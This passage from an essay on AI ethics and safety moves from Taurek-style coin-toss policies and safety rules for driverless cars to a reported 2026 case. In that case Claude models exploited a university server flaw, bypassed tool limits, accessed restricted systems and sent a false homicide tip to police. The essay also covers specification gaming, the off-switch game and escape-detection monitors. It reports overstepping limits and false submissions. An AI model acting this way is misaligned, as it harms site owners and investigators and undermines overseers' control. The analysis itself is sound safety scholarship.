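The last main group of theories denies that numbers matter in the usual way. John Taurek argued that each person suffers only their own death, so three deaths are not a greater harm than one. His followers disagree about what to do when someone can save either a few people or many. Applied to the car with failed brakes, their proposals give these results:

| Policy | Chance that the car swerves | Average deaths per crash |
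|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin weighted by the numbers | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 2 |

Another proposal lets the agent save either group, so it gives no average. D'Alessandro objects that even the weighted coin would be disastrous on a larger scale. He calculates that if a system used it to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, the chance of extinction would be one in three.

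This example doesn't work because the half who would die in the smaller disaster would also die in the larger one, so nobody gains from extinction. Followers of Taurek toss a coin only when one person's survival competes with another's, which isn't the case here. The objection does work against the fair coin when the groups compete, because a system that tossed one to choose between saving one person and saving a million others would abandon the million half the time.

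D'Alessandro also considers libertarian deontology, which is based on each person's ownership of themselves. It may avoid anti-natalism, because creating a child doesn't obviously involve using the child. But he doubts that the theory can protect a strong right to be left alone and still have a principled way to stop someone from engineering a deadly virus in their own garage.

#### Adding safety rules

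A developer might accept all this and add an absolute rule against killing that overrides the rest of the system's morality. D'Alessandro thinks risk makes this difficult. Almost any act has some chance of killing someone, so a car forbidden to take any such chance could not drive at all. Suppose the developer instead forbids any manoeuvre with more than a one in a million chance of killing. When the brakes fail, swerving and staying on course both exceed the limit, and the rule gives no reason to choose one death over three.

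The car therefore needs a second instruction for cases where every option breaks the first, and the obvious choice is to minimise deaths. It would then swerve when its brakes failed. The hospital car would still stop, as long as the first rule applies to killing but not to letting die. This combination makes a non-agent follow rules and also take account of results, and it fits Woollard's view about victims better than pure minimising does. It still leaves the limit arbitrary, which D'Alessandro also points out, and it doesn't settle whether braking so hard that the driver behind crashes and dies counts as killing. In a reply to readers of an earlier version of his paper, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI might behave like a lawyer looking for loopholes, but stressed that a system's behaviour depends on more than the wording of its rules.

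In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of approaches to AI safety, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) treat giving systems ethical principles as one method among several. The others include human supervision, research on how models work internally, and corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. These methods are directly relevant to the anti-natalist scenario, because a system can carry out a plan against humanity only if nobody notices and stops it in time.

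Putting safety first is open to a moral objection if the system is a person. Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* that designing persons who subordinate themselves to human interests would be like creating a race of slaves, even if they enjoyed serving. His objection doesn't apply to a driverless car with no interests of its own, so its makers can require it to stop, or to wreck itself against a wall, without wronging it.

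## Claude on live websites in 2026: harm from a system that pursues tasks

Designers can list in advance the few manoeuvres open to a driverless car in a crash, but nobody can list everything that an AI system might do when it browses the web and runs code. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during tests and in its own internal work, its Claude models had taken actions on real websites that the company never intended.

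### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on live websites, accessed data behind a fee or an access check, and bypassed limits on one of their own web tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

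Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes seven examples, some of which involved repeated actions. Anthropic is still searching its records and plans to disclose more. According to UA.News' summary in *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, none of which were processed.

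In one case, a model was using a university's public tool for a scientific calculation when the tool returned an error. The model found a weakness in the university's server and used it to finish the calculation, where most people would have reported the error or given up. Anthropic says most of the cases are forms of "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

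To Anthropic's knowledge, the cases involved no customer data. It judged that they had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

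After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An earlier suspension had covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. The company also dropped some public tests, moved others offline, and began fixing or removing training environments that encouraged models to get around restrictions. It announced no change to web access in the products it sells.

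### The false homicide tip

The best-known case happened at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The page did not describe a suspect, but the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, and submitted the form.

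Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. The tip gives that reading some support, since it included a request for the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

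The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". They also said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

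### What goal pursuit adds

The Therac-25 showed that software can kill people without pursuing a goal. When a hardware interlock tripped on the older Therac-20, the machine stopped and did not try another way to turn on the beam.

William James described the relevant difference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet along a fixed path, and if someone puts a card in between, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it, because his end is fixed and he changes his path to reach it. James took this pattern as a sign of a mind, but an observer can check for it without deciding whether a mind is behind it.

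On the university's server, Claude looked for ways around obstacles, more like Romeo than like the filings. This makes safety harder because a barrier that would stop ordinary faulty software may only lead such a system to look for another route, and closing the route it took last time does not close the others. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when the company tested them, which is encouraging, but the company already knew about those routes.

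The false tip illustrates a different danger. Nothing had blocked Haiku, and its instructions left it free to submit the form. A system can cause harm while doing only what its task allows if the task leaves out something important.

### Bostrom and Russell

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell explain why a system like this can be dangerous without malice. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that a system's intelligence, by which he means roughly its skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends, does not determine its final goals. A highly intelligent system could therefore, in principle, pursue almost any goal.

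Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It doesn't hate people, but they are made of useful material and might switch it off. A more modest goal might not help. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps using resources to check.

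Hooker and Kim would object that a system with such a goal is not fully rational, because they think rationality includes ethics. But Bostrom's argument requires only that the system be good at finding means to its goal, and Kant allowed that a being could have that skill and never suspect that there was a moral law. A better objection is that Bostrom's claim is only about what is possible, and doesn't show that systems trained on human writing are likely to end up with goals as strange as making paperclips.

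Russell's argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) depends less on strange goals. Engineers usually give a machine an objective and make it good at achieving it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the machine may sacrifice it completely for a small gain in what the objective does include. A car programmed only to minimise travel time will take every corner as fast as its tyres allow, because its objective gives no weight to the passengers' comfort. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that his food did too.

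Haiku's task had a gap of this kind. It called for an example task on each page, regardless of whether the words in the form were true or who would read them. A related problem can arise in training, when an environment that rewards workarounds teaches a model to satisfy the letter of its training but not the spirit. Anthropic calls this "specification gaming".

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

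1. A system can be good at finding ways to complete a task whether or not it understands or cares about morality.
2. The task, as people specify it, often leaves out things that matter to them.
3. Some of the most effective ways of completing the task will damage those things, and nothing in the task counts against using them.
4. A capable system may therefore cause serious harm with no wish to harm anyone.

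According to this argument, capability and a badly specified goal are enough to make a system dangerous, but neither is necessary. The Therac-25 harmed patients even though it had little capability, and a well-specified system can still serve a malicious user.

### Asking before acting

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them stop it. He and three colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an action has value u for a person, and the machine doesn't know u. The machine can act, do nothing, or ask the person, who will allow the action only if u is positive. The expected values are:

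Act: E[u]

Do nothing: 0

Ask: E[max(u, 0)]

Say there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Asking has an expected value of 8, because the person prevents the bad outcome. If asking doesn't reduce the value of the outcome and the person judges correctly, asking never does worse than the other two options.

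Experiments with coding agents suggest that asking for the user's consent helps in practice. Playtech's Romanian news article *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study called *Overeager Coding Agents*. The share of tests in which Claude Code did more than the user had asked rose from 0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed one sentence about getting the user's consent.

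But people don't always judge correctly. *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (Exame, Brazil, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that constant requests for approval tire people, who then pay less attention to what they approve. In the example above, if the person approved everything, the value of asking would fall back to 4.

### Three objections

One objection is that "goal" is only a convenient description of what a language model does. The question is unsettled even at Anthropic, whose *Alignment Science Blog* lists work from early 2026 on whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" that takes nonsensical actions. Another post discusses the idea that Claude is something like a character in a story that an AI generates. On that view, Haiku may have written a witness's tip because that is what belongs in a tip form. Asking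 the model would not settle the matter. According to the Russian report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic cautions that a model's explanations are not reliable evidence of its motives.

The objection is a good reason not to credit Claude with a desire to finish its calculation. It matters less for safety, because the university needs to know whether a model will look for a way past an error, and the model's behaviour can show that. Whether a system pursues one goal consistently does affect predictions about more powerful systems. A consistent system could carry out a long plan like the paperclip machine's, while a hot mess would do damage more haphazardly.

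A second objection is that the fault lies in the deployment, because Anthropic gave models access to the live internet with loose instructions, and many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. This is largely right about responsibility, and the badly specified goal in Russell's argument is itself a human mistake. Playtech also describes a study that gave coding agents 2,208 vaguely worded requests. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

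The model also makes a difference. Exame reports a test in which Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments. Mythos 5 misused forbidden resources in 25.8% of scenarios, while the newest models did so in between 0.6% and 1.6%. Poor deployment can't explain that difference, because all six models faced the same test. Stating the rules of the environment also reduced attempts to go beyond it, so both the instructions and the model need attention.

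The third objection is that these harms were small. On the counterfactual account, the false tip may have harmed nobody, since no investigator read it, but that was partly luck. Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*, a Czech article, points out that with a weaker filter a similar tip could have misled detectives. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, quotes Anthropic as saying more broadly that the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more powerful. That is a good reason to take precautions now, but it is not evidence for anything like the paperclip scenario, which also requires a system that can defeat every attempt to stop it.

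### Would moral agency change the precautions?

Even if Claude were proved to be a moral agent, Anthropic would still need to limit which websites its models could reach, because moral agents also do wrong. Banks, for example, require a second signature on large transfers even though their employees are moral agents.

The same limits would be necessary, for the same reasons, whether or not the model has a will. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety test as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Engineers can estimate that propensity and build safeguards without knowing whether the model has a will. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

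A system does not have to be a moral agent for us to give it more freedom. We give colleagues more freedom when their record leads us to trust them, and a system that is not a moral agent can also have a good record. We can also explain the reasons for a rule to a language model and see whether its behaviour improves, whatever we believe about its conscience.

If Claude were proven to be a moral agent, it might deserve some of the blame for the tip, and retraining it whenever its conduct was inconvenient would be harder to justify. If it were a moral patient, its interests would also limit what people could do to it in the name of safety. Neither would be a reason to let it use a police website unsupervised.

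### Would "do not deceive" have stopped the tip?

Developers already write prohibitions into the documents that guide their models, and a ban on deception seems to fit this case. Whether it would have worked depends on what "deceive" means. If deceiving requires an intention to mislead, and Anthropic is right that Haiku was only producing example content, the tip did not break the rule. By Singh's definitions, the tip would be closer to a joke than a lie, since an example can serve its purpose even if nobody believes it.

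Kant's universal-law test has the same difficulty. If the maxim is to fill in forms with invented content to complete an exercise, the exercise succeeds as soon as the website accepts the text. The website would still accept it if everyone did this and the police stopped believing tips. The maxim therefore passes on the practical reading, unless the police took the form down.

A rule against writing anything false would cover the tip but also forbid fiction. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, an essay on AI systems that contact the authorities, notes that planning a murder and writing a murder mystery are obviously different, yet a machine has to guess which one a user intends. It concludes that nobody can write reasonable rules for every situation in advance.

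A better rule would be not to give people false information where they are likely to take it as true. To follow it, Haiku would have had to recognise that:

- the form was live and belonged to the police;
- anything it wrote there would count as a witness's report;
- there was no witness, and the page contained no description for anyone to match;
- somebody might act on the report, for example by questioning people on that street.

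A current language model could probably answer all of these questions correctly if asked. But nobody asked Haiku, so it would have had to raise them itself before submitting the form. The experiments by Zhu and Lazar also suggest that models are better at listing relevant facts than at using them.

Even an explicit rule can fail if the model gets a fact wrong. In another test, Haiku had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times anyway, because it expected one more confirmation page.

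A control outside the model doesn't depend on such judgements. According to Centrum.cz, Google's approach to web-browsing agents requires the user to confirm before the agent sends a message or submits a form. With that control, the tip in July would not have been sent until the user confirmed it, and anyone who read it first would have seen that it was written as a witness statement although there was no witness.
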